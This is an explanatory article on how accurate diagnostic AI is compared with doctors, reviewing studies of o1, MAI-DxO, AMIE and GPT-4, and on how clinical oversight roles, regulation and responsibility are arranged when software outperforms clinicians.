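# Human oversight and responsibility when diagnostic AI is more accurate than doctors

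## What can a diagnostic AI be allowed to do, and what does oversight mean?

Diagnostic AI is software that infers a patient's condition from images, signals, text or conversation. Hospitals use it to look for bleeding on head scans and tumours on mammograms, and researchers now test language models on whole written cases. In some of these tests, the software reaches the correct diagnosis more often than doctors do. Most safety arrangements still rely on a doctor to check the software's output, which assumes that the doctor is the better judge. If that assumption is wrong, it is unclear what the check is for and who should be held responsible when a patient is harmed.

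*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), uses the example of a hospital that runs software to look for acute bleeding on head CT scans. In an invented case with this setting, a 71-year-old woman who takes a blood thinner comes in after a fall. The software highlights a small area beside the skull and gives a high probability of haemorrhage. The radiologist sees a streak there of the kind that bone often leaves on a CT image. In the hospital's own audits, the software has been right more often than the radiologists. The staff should reverse the blood thinner at once if she is bleeding, but doing so would needlessly expose her to the risk of a clot if she is not. Somebody has to decide within the hour, and doing nothing would leave any bleeding untreated.

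### Narrow image readers and language models

The software in this case only takes a head CT and returns a probability and a marked region. It cannot ask which drugs the patient takes. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text to answer questions, can work through a whole case, from the complaint and history to the test results. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes one such system, g-AMIE, which interviews the patient and then prepares a summary for a physician, with a proposed diagnosis and plan.

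LLMs are harder to test. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which includes LLMs. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency starts from the premise that these devices accept open-ended inputs and can respond differently to similar ones, so nobody can test every input in advance. The FDA is therefore considering a competence test loosely modelled on how physicians are trained and evaluated. The discussion paper is not guidance and is not binding. MedTech Dive later reported that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, so regulators' practical experience so far is with narrower software.

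### What "more accurate" measures

To judge whether the software or the radiologist is right, someone has to establish what the patient had. The best available finding is called the reference standard. For the woman with the head injury, it might be a repeat scan the next day or the verdict of a panel of specialists. Reference standards can be unreliable. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The diagnosis requires abnormal plasma cells to make up at least 10% of the marrow, and experienced specialists disagree about borderline cells often enough to change some patients' diagnoses. When developers settle such disagreements by majority vote, the data no longer show the doubt. A model that then scores 94% has matched a professional convention 94% of the time. Where the standard is a panel's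 opinion, "better than doctors" means that the software agrees with the panel more often than individual doctors do.

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom a test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it correctly clears. Developers can usually raise one at the expense of the other by moving the threshold at which the software raises a flag. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite studies in which software tuned to clear normal chest X-rays reached a sensitivity above 99%, with a specificity of only 28% to 67%. The proportion of chest X-rays that show disease varies from 1% to 20% in the literature that *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviews. A round example within those ranges is 1,000 films, 100 of them abnormal, and software with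 a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50%:

| | Abnormal films | Normal films | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags | 99 | 450 | 549 |
| Software clears | 1 | 450 | 451 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A doctor who has a result needs its predictive value, which is the chance that the result is correct. The positive predictive value here is 99 out of 549, or 18%, so a flagged film is still probably normal. The negative predictive value is 450 out of 451, or 99.8%. The same software would have different predictive values in a different population. With 10 abnormal films per 1,000, the positive predictive value drops to about 2%, and with 200 it rises to 33%.

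Overall accuracy, the share of all films that the software gets right, is 55% in this example. A program that called every film normal would score 90% but miss every sick patient. Gitau warns of the same problem in bone marrow samples, where the cells that decide the diagnosis may be a small minority. Anyone claiming that software is more accurate than doctors therefore needs to specify the measure, the threshold and the population. The claim is clearest when the software has higher sensitivity than the doctors at the same specificity, or higher specificity at the same sensitivity.

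Yes-or-no scoring works better for AI systems that check for a single condition than for LLMs. A doctor who sees a patient with chest pain draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings, usually with the most likely first. Researchers who test LLMs on whole cases may count a success only when the correct condition is first on the list, or when it is anywhere in the top five or ten. The same system can score much higher under the looser standard.

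### From a diagnosis to a decision

A correct diagnosis does not settle whether to test further, treat or wait. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss whose chest X-ray is reported as normal. The report may be accurate, but the patient may still need a CT scan.

The decision to order a CT scan depends on its benefit and harm as well as the probability of disease. Let *p* be the probability of disease, *B* the benefit of a scan to a patient who has the disease, and *H* the harm to one who does not. Scanning is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or when *p* exceeds *H*/(*B* + *H*). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. In the example above, a flag therefore justifies a scan when it means an 18% chance of disease, but not in the population with few abnormal films, where it means a 2% chance. Software can estimate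 *p*, but a person has to weigh *B* and *H*, which depend on the patient's age, other illnesses and wishes. This can happen at the bedside or earlier, when a manufacturer or hospital sets the level at which the software raises a flag.

Different diagnoses can therefore support the same action. The radiologist and the software may give very different probabilities that the woman has a bleed, but a repeat scan in a few hours might be sensible on either estimate.

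FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* describes an international framework that sorts software into four risk categories, based partly on whether its output informs clinical management, drives it, or serves to treat or diagnose. According to JD Supra, software informs when it gathers data or treatment options for the clinician, and drives when, for example, it picks up early signs of a disease. The framework puts diagnosing and treating in one class, but a hospital can separate them by letting software name the disease while a doctor chooses the treatment.

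### Five roles, in order of authority

| Role | Effect of the output | Who acts on it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | Appears beside the doctor's own reading | The doctor | The same doctor, by overriding it |
| Triage of the queue | Moves urgent-looking scans forward | The radiologist who opens the next scan | The radiologist, who still reads every scan |
| One of two readers | Counts as one of two independent readings | The screening programme | The human reader, or whoever settles disagreements |
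| Clearing normal cases | Becomes the report on films it classes as normal | The doctor who requested the film | That doctor, by asking for a radiologist's reading |
| Full autonomous use | Gives the diagnosis, or starts treatment, in every case within its remit | The clinic or patient, or the software itself | A clinician who steps in, or whoever can switch the system off |

The head-scan software in the invented case gives a second opinion. Triage software gives the doctor less information. FDA's *Product Classification* limits it to prioritising scans and notifying clinicians. Under the US rule that FindLaw reproduces, it may not point to a location in the image or remove a case from the reading queue, and ordinary care remains the default for every patient. Triage still ranks above a second opinion here because it reorders the queue before any doctor has looked at the scans. If the software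 misses a patient's bleed, that patient waits longer while others move ahead, and the radiologist has no particular reason to notice.

In breast screening programmes in much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram, and AI can replace one of them. If the software and the remaining radiologist agree that the image is normal, usually nobody else looks at it.

When AI clears normal cases, radiologists read only the remaining ones. In the example of 1,000 films, the AI would clear 451, including one with an abnormality that nobody had seen, and radiologists would read the other 549. Nash and colleagues note that the company Oxipit has obtained a CE mark, the European approval for sale, for software that reports chest X-rays with no abnormality, but that British rules still require a human to sign the report. Fully autonomous use also covers positive findings. For example, IDx-DR automatically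 detects diabetic eye disease, according to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*.

No single scale has won general acceptance, and the word "autonomous" causes particular trouble. The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes that US doctors use to bill for procedures, revised its own classification in May 2026. AMA's *CPT Appendix S* sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, and divides the autonomous class into levels:

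- At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician must accept or reject it.
- At Level II the clinician gets a reasonable opportunity to cancel the action before it happens.
- At Level III the software starts the action, which continues unless a clinician intervenes.

The AMA's definition of "autonomous" therefore includes software whose recommendations never take effect until a doctor acts on them. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a study of deployment in sub-Saharan Africa, uses the word only for systems whose output can lead to clinical action without mandatory human review. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) requires a system to run the whole workflow, from image quality to follow-up appointments, and finds that none fully does so yet. For questions of oversight, the most useful definition is that use is autonomous when the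 output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case.

### Two kinds of oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risk of harm. An overseer needs information good enough to reveal a problem, and the authority and means to act on it. They distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's AI-written report, from systemic oversight, such as a developer watching for declining performance across many patients and retraining the model. They add a compliance layer, in which an official enforces rules and contracts.

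Real-time oversight means case-by-case review, in which a clinician checks each output before it affects the patient. For example, g-AMIE may not give the patient a diagnosis or plan until a physician has reviewed the case. System-level oversight covers overall performance, through validation before use, audits, monitoring and the power to switch the system off. Case-by-case review can protect the individual patient if the reviewer can tell a wrong output from a right one. An audit comes too late to protect that patient, but it can reveal a fault that no single case would show, such as lower sensitivity in one ethnic group or on one make of scanner.

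Removing the first kind of oversight makes the second harder. Nash and colleagues point out that hospitals find reporting errors partly by comparing one radiologist's report with another's, which they can't do when no radiologist reports the film. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the films the software has cleared.

Utah has tried reducing physician review in stages. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a pilot in which software from Nolla Health grades a patient's acne from a face scan and prescribes a cream or gel. A physician checks the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and reviews those for the next 400 afterwards, on a weekly basis. After that, a physician spot-checks at least 10% each month. In a separate scheme for prescription renewals, the Utah Department of Commerce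 requires the AI to agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which a doctor reviews beforehand, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which doctors review afterwards.

Judging diagnostic software by how often it agrees with doctors is reasonable while doctors are more accurate. This test cannot show that the software is better than doctors, because each case in which the software is right and the doctor is wrong counts against the software.

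### The parties

Six parties have a stake in the outcome. The doctor examines the patient and may override the software. The hospital buys the system and decides its role and how much time staff have to check it. The manufacturer builds and tests it and writes the instructions for use, and the regulator decides whether and for what purpose the manufacturer may sell it. Some insurers pay for care, and others cover doctors and hospitals against claims. The AMA's classification matters to the insurers that pay for care. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* counts 43 billing codes that follow it, up from one in 2021. The patient bears the physical harm and may not want the arrangement. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology and 5% supported its autonomous use.

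These parties may have responsibility, accountability or liability. Responsibility is the duty to do a task properly, and it exists before anything goes wrong. Accountability is the obligation to explain afterwards what happened and to face the consequences. Liability is the legal obligation to pay for harm or accept another penalty. Different parties can hold these obligations. For example, a radiologist can be responsible for reading a scan while the hospital that employs her is liable for her mistake.

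Manufacturers and healthcare providers each have reason to place responsibility on the other. Nash and colleagues report that manufacturers' instructions for radiology software typically make the clinician responsible for every resulting decision. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, describes provider groups lobbying the FDA to make developers responsible instead, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* leaves accountability with any clinician who reviews and endorses an output. That is easiest to defend when the review gives the clinician a real chance to catch the error, and Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible without giving them the power to prevent harm. When software clears a chest X-ray that no radiologist opens,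 no clinician has endorsed the result, and Nash and colleagues find no established framework for deciding who is responsible for a missed tumour.

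## How good is the evidence that diagnostic AI is more accurate than doctors?

Recent LLMs usually diagnose written cases more accurately than generalist doctors given the same cases. In at least one large test, this was true even when the doctors could look things up. The evidence is weaker for the records of ordinary emergency patients, and for images its strength depends on the kind of software. Nearly all of these studies compare AI working alone with doctors working alone, and none of the tests described here changed a patient's treatment.

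### Six experiments on one family of models

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They tested OpenAI's o1 series, LLMs that work through intermediate steps before they answer. Five of their six experiments used o1-preview, an early release, on written cases. The sixth used the finished o1 on hospital records. In the table, attending doctors are fully qualified and residents are still in specialist training.

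| Task | Cases | Result for the model | Result for doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| List possible diagnoses for difficult published cases | 143 | Correct diagnosis on the list in 78.3% | Lower, on 101 cases shared with an earlier study |
| Write up the reasoning in teaching cases | 20, in four stages each | Perfect score in 78 of 80 write-ups | Attending doctors 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 |
| Choose the next steps in a patient's care | 5 | Median score 89% | Median score 34% |
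| Diagnose cases that nobody has published | 6 | Median score 97% | Median score 74% |
| Estimate the probability of disease before and after a test | 5 | Similar to the older model GPT-4 | Estimates far more scattered |
| Give a second opinion on emergency patients | 76 | Right or nearly right at triage in 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% for two attending doctors |

The 143 published cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), which prints hospital case conferences on patients who were hard to diagnose. Researchers have tested diagnostic software on this series since the 1950s.

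Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the model outperformed doctors in every experiment, but two of the differences they report were not statistically significant. On the six unpublished cases, the model scored an estimated 20 percentage points higher than doctors who had the usual reference sources. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 41 points, so six cases are too few to rule out chance. In the teaching cases, the researchers also counted "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which are dangerous conditions that a doctor should consider from the start. The model's initial lists included a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than the doctors' lists.

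The largest differences may also overstate the model's advantage. The score for write-ups measures how well someone documents their reasoning, so a doctor who reached the right answer but wrote a short note would lose points. Some of the model's lead in choosing next steps may have a similar cause, because graders used a checklist and an LLM can easily write a thorough answer.

For most of the written cases, the doctors' results came from earlier studies, while the researchers ran the model on the same cases and had its answers newly graded. In the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), two of the authors graded the model's lists of diagnoses for the NEJM cases, with no doctors' lists mixed in to disguise the source. The journal version dropped the word "superhuman" and has 76 emergency patients instead of 79, with slightly different scores.

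### Emergency patients at three points in their care

The experiment on emergency patients is the most informative of the six, because it used real records and the graders did not know the source of each answer. The researchers selected patients at random from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. They took each patient's record as it stood at triage, after the emergency doctor's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. At each stage, two attending doctors in internal medicine, o1 and the older model GPT-4o each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attending doctors scored the lists from 0 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 meant the list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

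| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51 patients) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences between o1 and the doctors at triage and at the emergency doctor's assessment, but not at admission, where o1 was right about two more patients than Doctor 1. The doctors gained more than o1 from the extra information available by admission. Compared with triage, Doctor 1 was right about 18 more patients, Doctor 2 about 15 more, and o1 about 11 more.

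The study did not test why this happened, but a likely explanation is that a triage record is short and fits many diseases, which favors whoever can recall more of them. An LLM has read about nearly all of them. By admission, blood tests and scans have ruled out most of these diseases or shown the diagnosis, so a competent doctor can reach it too. The paper describes the gap as widest at triage, which is true for Doctor 1, but Doctor 2 was furthest behind at the next stage.

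The scoring was reasonably well blinded. When asked whether a human or an AI had written each list, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. The first grader guessed correctly for another 15%, so almost all of that grader's guesses were right. Some lists were evidently recognizable, though probably too few to explain the result. The graders gave exactly the same score only 54% of the time, so deciding what counted as "very close" took a good deal of judgment.

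The two doctors in the comparison never saw the patients, and they were internists rather than emergency physicians. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency staff mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. The triage nurse needs to know that the woman who fell while taking a blood thinner must have a scan soon, and a list of five diagnoses with the right one ranked fourth would add little.

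### A test that reveals the case step by step

In the NEJM experiment, o1-preview received all the findings at once, whereas a doctor normally has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft researchers built both a test that includes these decisions and a system to take it, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, describes them, and *Science* published a later version in October 2026.

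The test uses 304 cases from the same NEJM series. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. An LLM called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. If someone orders a test not mentioned in the published case, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In early trials it replied "not available" instead, which revealed that the line of investigation was wrong.

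A second LLM, the Judge, compares the final answer with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. It counts a 4 or 5 as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same. The software also adds up the cost of the work-up, at $300 per visit plus a large US health system's price for each test.

Since LLMs run the test as well as take it, the researchers had physicians check the ones running it. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which gave away the diagnosis. Physicians also graded 112 final diagnoses and disagreed with the Judge on five. In four of the five, they thought the Judge had been too strict.

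MAI-DxO makes a single LLM play five doctors who debate the case:

- one keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions;
- one picks the tests that best distinguish between them;
- one argues against the leading diagnosis;
- one looks for cheaper ways to get the same information;
- one checks that the panel's requests are valid and consistent.

Nori and colleagues give the example of a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's model o3, working without the panel, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, the same model considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser before it ordered anything. It reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

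In the *Science* version, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2% of the NEJM cases correctly and generalist doctors 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 cases from a database of emergency department records, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%.

Those doctors could use references, including textbooks and the internet, according to Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*. The doctors in the preprint could not, because the NEJM cases and their answers are online, and they scored only 19.9%. SMARTmania's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla* gives 22% for doctors without references in the published study. Access to references therefore raised doctors' accuracy by about 14 percentage points, which still left them 47 points behind the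 system. Microsoft's claim of a nearly fourfold advantage applies only to doctors without references. The system was a little over twice as accurate as doctors who had them.

IBTimes UK also reports that MAI-DxO's tests cost an estimated one-third to one-half as much as the doctors' tests. In the preprint, the system's most accurate setting scored 85.5% and cost $7,184 per case, more than twice the doctors' average of $2,963, while a budget setting scored 79.9% for about $2,400. These are list prices in a simulation, so they do not show that a hospital would save money.

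Much of the accuracy came from the underlying LLM. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short, basic prompt solved 78.9% of the NEJM cases at about $8,400 each. The panel of simulated doctors raised accuracy by about four percentage points and lowered the cost by about $3,000. On the emergency cases, it made no significant difference to accuracy or cost. A general-purpose model can therefore outscore generalist doctors on this test without special medical software.

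### Conversations with simulated patients

Google's researchers tested whether an LLM could take the history itself. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025) describes their system, AMIE, which g-AMIE builds on. Trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors by text chat, without knowing which was which. Specialists then assessed the conversations and the lists of diagnoses.

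AMIE's lists were more accurate than the doctors'. The specialists also rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, some of which concerned empathy and manner. The format somewhat favoured the AI, because people normally use LLMs through text chat, while primary care doctors are used to seeing and hearing their patients. Actors also work from a prepared case, so they are less likely than real patients to forget a symptom or bring up three unrelated complaints. Google has since studied AMIE in real urgent care visits while doctors watched, according to Inc. Russia.

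### Images

Software for a single imaging task has beaten specialists in some controlled comparisons. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha and colleagues, 2024), one of the largest, compared an AI system with 62 radiologists on 400 prostate MRI scans. The AI's area under the curve was 0.91, and the radiologists averaged 0.86. This measure is the chance that the AI or a radiologist ranks a random patient with significant cancer above a random patient without it.

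The radiologists in that comparison worked outside their normal clinics. Saha and colleagues also found that the AI performed about as well as the radiologists who made the original readings in routine care, who had the patient's history and could consult colleagues. The AI was therefore better than a radiologist working alone under test conditions, but not clearly better than radiologists in routine care.

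General-purpose models have done much worse with images. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta et al., 2025) tested several LLMs that accept images on 50 difficult scans. Board-certified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so the size of that gap is out of date. The result still shows that the same model can be far ahead of generalists on written cases, where somebody has already described what the scan shows, and far behind specialists when it has to read the scan itself.

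### Studies with less favourable results

People often cite two studies as evidence against the claim that LLMs diagnose better than doctors. In the more recent one, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 general-purpose LLMs, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4, on 29 standardised cases presented in stages. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that medical students scored the answers at each stage against the MSD Manual, a standard medical reference. Every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at drawing up a differential diagnosis.

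This appears to contradict the emergency department experiment, in which o1 did well at triage, but the two studies scored the list of diagnoses differently. Brodeur and colleagues gave credit if the patient's actual condition was on the list, while Rao and colleagues scored the list as a whole. A list can include the right answer and still omit a dangerous alternative that a careful doctor would want to rule out. The results for cannot-miss diagnoses, where o1-preview had no clear advantage over doctors, fit this explanation.

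A low score against a manual also does not show that doctors would do better. Rao's results matter most for autonomous use, because software that orders its own tests will not test for a condition missing from its list of possible diagnoses. A doctor using the list may think of the missing condition anyway.

The older study, *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager et al., 2024), tested LLMs on 2,400 real cases of patients with one of four common abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. The LLMs diagnosed patients less accurately than doctors and often failed to follow treatment guidelines. Their answers also changed when the researchers presented the same information in a different order.

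Hager and colleagues tested openly available models from the generation of Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence about the models of 2026. GPT-5 did much better than doctors on Microsoft's emergency cases, which came from the same hospital's records. The tasks were different, so this does not directly overturn the earlier result, but it does suggest that the models have improved a great deal. A model can become more accurate on average and still be sensitive to the order of information, giving a different answer when a nurse enters the blood results before the history. A benchmark that runs each case once will not detect this.

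### Objections to the comparisons

**The AI was compared with the wrong doctors.** A hospital would normally send patients like those in the NEJM to a specialist or a team. The preprint on MAI-DxO compared it with 17 primary care doctors and four hospital generalists. The researchers asked them to complete as many cases as they could, and they spent an average of 12 minutes on each. The published comparison did not include specialists either.

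Nori and colleagues reply that no single doctor could master the whole range of cases, and they ask whether researchers should compare an AI with an individual or with an entire hospital team. They see the most promise for AI in remote and poorly resourced places. The right comparison depends on what the software would replace. A lone generalist is a fair comparison for a rural clinic with no specialist within reach, but the result doesn't show whether the AI would do better than the people who would handle the case in a teaching hospital.

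**The cases were unusual.** Medical journals choose instructive cases. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of their NEJM patients were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the study could not measure MAI-DxO's specificity. A system biased towards rare and serious diseases would do well on these cases but could send many patients in an ordinary clinic for needless biopsies.

This objection applies less to the emergency records, because Brodeur and colleagues selected the patients at random and gave the model the notes as staff had written them. The advantage over doctors was smaller on these records than on the journal cases. It was also smaller on Microsoft's emergency cases, at 33 percentage points instead of 47. These lower figures are a better starting point for estimating the benefit to ordinary patients.

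**A long list of diagnoses can score well even when the first one is wrong.** On the 143 NEJM cases, o1-preview put the correct diagnosis first in 52% and somewhere on its list in 78.3%. Counting near misses and helpful suggestions raises the figure to 97.9%. The 52% is the relevant figure for a doctor who has to start treatment within the hour, while the 78.3% is useful to one who wants to know what else to consider.

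The best comparisons avoid this problem. In the emergency department experiment, the doctors and the models could each name up to five conditions. MAI-DxO and the doctors it was compared with each had to give a single final diagnosis. On the 101 NEJM cases with results for doctors, o1-preview was more accurate than the doctors whether only the top diagnosis counted or any of the top ten.

**The tests left out parts of a doctor's work.** Brodeur and colleagues stress that they tested text alone, although doctors also notice how distressed a patient is and look at scans themselves. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) objects that MAI-DxO questioned another AI agent, the Gatekeeper, which retrieved details from existing records. A real patient may misunderstand a question or forget when the pain started.

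Text-only tests can lower doctors' scores by withholding information they would use in person. They can also raise the model's score by giving it observations that a clinician has already made, such as "the patient looks unwell". An AI that had to collect those observations itself might do worse, so a test on finished notes supports using it as a second opinion more than using it in place of the examining doctor.

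**The training data may have included the answers.** LLMs are trained on huge collections of text, which could include the published cases. Brodeur and colleagues compared cases from before and after o1-preview's training cutoff. The model scored 79.8% on the earlier cases and 73.5% on the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the percentages imply that there were only about 34 later cases, too few to rule out a modest effect from cases being in the training data.

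Microsoft's team kept the 56 most recent cases hidden while developing MAI-DxO, and it did about as well on them as on the rest. Most of those cases appeared after the training data for the preprint's models ended, which guards against memorisation. This safeguard is probably weaker in the published study, because GPT-5 and its successors were trained on newer text. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the AI's lead on emergency patients at Beth Israel, because their records are private.

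**Averages can hide failures in some groups.** Brodeur and colleagues say that performance may vary with the diagnosis, the patient's characteristics and the place of treatment, but they didn't examine these factors. Their sample of 76 patients was too small to examine them reliably, since a group making up a tenth of it would have only seven or eight people. A model could be better than doctors overall but worse for pregnant women, and none of these studies would show it.

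The evidence from real records also comes from very few places. The patients in Brodeur's study, Hager's study and Microsoft's emergency cases were all treated at Beth Israel Deaconess. A model that does well on this hospital's notes may do less well where staff write shorter notes, order fewer tests or see different diseases. The research groups overlap too. Microsoft's Eric Horvitz co-wrote both the MAI-DxO preprint and the study by Brodeur and colleagues. One of that study's senior authors is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. These ties do not make the results wrong, but independent teams at other hospitals have not yet repeated the results on this scale.

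### Newer models

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and *Science* published the results 19 months later. Brodeur and colleagues note that newer models had already replaced it and expect those to do as well or better. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is the most recent model with published results on Microsoft's test. Inc. Russia reports that it solved almost 87% of the NEJM cases with MAI-DxO. On the emergency cases, it scored about 85% with or without the simulated panel, compared with 46.8% for the doctors. SMARTmania notes that the study left out the leading models of autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5.

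These models probably do at least as well on written cases, but a hospital could not assume that of any particular model. With only a short instruction, GPT-5.5 solved 72% of the NEJM cases, while the older GPT-5 solved 78.9% under the same conditions. An update can therefore make a model less accurate when it is used one way and more accurate when it is used another.

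## Do doctors working with an AI do better than either alone?

The studies described so far mostly compare AI alone with doctors alone. In most hospitals, a doctor would use the AI and make the final decision, so patients would get the accuracy of the doctor with AI. Most experiments find that doctors with AI do better than doctors alone. But when the AI is more accurate than the doctor, the doctor with AI usually doesn't do better than the AI alone.

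A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose that an AI is right about 80 of 100 patients and a doctor is right about 60, and that their mistakes are unrelated:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 48 | 32 |
| AI wrong | 12 | 8 |

A doctor who accepted every answer from the AI would go from 60 correct diagnoses to 80 without contributing anything. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises this point about studies in which the AI is more accurate than the people it advises. In such studies, people can easily do better with the AI than alone, but that improvement doesn't explain why a human should take part at all, apart from ethical and legal reasons.

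To get more than 80 right, the doctor has to override the AI in some of the 12 cases where only she is right and accept its answer in most of the 32 where only the AI is right. If she overrides it in 6 of the 12 and 10 of the 32, together they get 76 right, more than she would alone but fewer than the AI would. If she always chose correctly between her answer and the AI's, they would get 92 right, because both are wrong about the other eight patients.

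### Three trials with GPT-4

In three randomised trials, researchers gave doctors GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, to help with written cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) and *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning et al., 2026) tested diagnosis. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) tested management, meaning decisions about further tests and treatment. In each trial, the researchers also had GPT-4 answer the cases alone.

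| Trial | Number of doctors | Doctors alone | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (Goh and colleagues) | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Diagnosis with a written synthesis (Everett and colleagues) | 70 | 75% | 85% if GPT-4 answered first, 82% if the doctor did | 87% |
| Management (Goh et al., 2025) | 92 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |

The first row gives medians and the other two give averages. Everett and colleagues also report a median of 89.5% for GPT-4 alone, which appears as 90% in their abstract.

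In a 2024 trial of diagnosis, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to use either GPT-4 plus their usual reference sources or the reference sources alone. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so the answers could not have been in GPT-4's training data. For each case, the doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, picked the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. The graders did not know which group each doctor was in.

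GPT-4 made little difference to the doctors' scores (adjusted difference 2 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

The 92% and the 76% are shares of the points on a grading sheet, though people often quote them as rates of correct diagnosis. The sheet had 19 points in total, according to Everett and colleagues, who also used it. Two points were for the final diagnosis, and most of the rest were for the list of diagnoses and the findings for and against each. Thorough writing therefore earns points, as it did in the tests of o1-preview. On the final diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.0, so the trial doesn't rule out that GPT-4 helped doctors reach the correct diagnosis.

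The comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory and rests on 18 answers, three for each of the six cases. The researchers had also refined their prompt over several rounds, while the doctors wrote their own with no training, and 14 of the 50 doctors had used the chatbot once or never. Many of the doctors probably never saw an answer as good as the ones that earned 92%. The gap between 76% and 92% therefore combines the difficulty of getting a good answer out of GPT-4 with the difficulty of using it well, and the trial cannot separate the two.

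Everett and colleagues tried to solve the first problem by writing instructions that made GPT-4 follow a fixed procedure, which they tested on the same six cases. The doctor pasted in the whole case, and GPT-4 and the doctor each analysed it. GPT-4 then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. One group of 27 doctors saw GPT-4's analysis before giving their own, while another group of 43 gave theirs first. All of them could question GPT-4 before submitting their final answers.

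Doctors scored 10 points above the baseline when GPT-4 answered first and 7 points above it when the doctors answered first. Both differences were statistically significant. However, the baseline came from the first answers of the doctors who were about to get a second opinion, rather than from a separate group. These doctors may have taken less care over answers they knew they could revise. This is probably not a large problem, because the separate control group in the 2024 trial scored almost the same on the same cases.

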